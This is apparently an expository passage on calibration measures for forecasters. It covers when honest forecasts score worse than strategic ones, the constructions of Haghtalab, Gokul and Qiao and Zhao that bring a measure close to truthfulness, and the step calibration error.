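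A short example shows the idea of the proof for measures that ignore the order of the rounds. Suppose a fair coin decides the weather on each of ten days, and then it is certain to rain on each of the next ten. An honest forecaster says 50% on the first ten days and 100% on the rest. With probability $1/1024$, the first ten days are all dry, so none of her 50% forecasts is followed by rain. In that case, if she keeps saying 50% on the last ten days, it will have rained on exactly half of her 50% days. A measure that gives better scores to calibrated records must then give her a better score for saying 50% when she knows it will rain, at least when the record is long enough.

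A forecaster is tempted to misreport only after very unlikely histories, so a measure can come extremely close to being truthful. Haghtalab and colleagues calculate the smooth calibration error on a random subset of the rounds. The forecaster can't tell which past errors will count, so she gains little by making dishonest forecasts to offset them, and the expected error of honest forecasts is within a constant factor of the lowest achievable. Gokul and colleagues subtract an allowance for bad luck from the smooth error and add a small multiple of the Brier score. With their measure, the factor approaches 1 almost exponentially fast as the number of rounds grows.

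An honest forecaster can score worse than a strategic one under a calibration measure designed to protect users. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (Qiao and Zhao, 2025) considers measures that limit every user's regret compared with acting on one fixed forecast throughout. If such a measure is also complete, there are cases in which an honest forecaster has a cumulative error proportional to $T$ while a strategic one has an error of order $\sqrt T$. This happens because users' decisions can change abruptly at a threshold, so the measure has to change abruptly too.

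The advantage of dishonest forecasting largely disappears if small random changes affect the true chances. Qiao and Zhao propose the step calibration error, which adds up outcome minus forecast over all rounds with a forecast at or below some threshold and takes the largest absolute total over all thresholds. For the 100-day record it is 6, because of the surplus of rain at the 30% level. If the error is calculated on random subsets of the rounds and outcomes are independent, honest forecasting has an expected error within a constant factor of the lowest possible. If the chances depend on earlier outcomes but include random noise of size $c$, the factor grows only like $\sqrt{\log(1/c)}$, apart from a small additive error.
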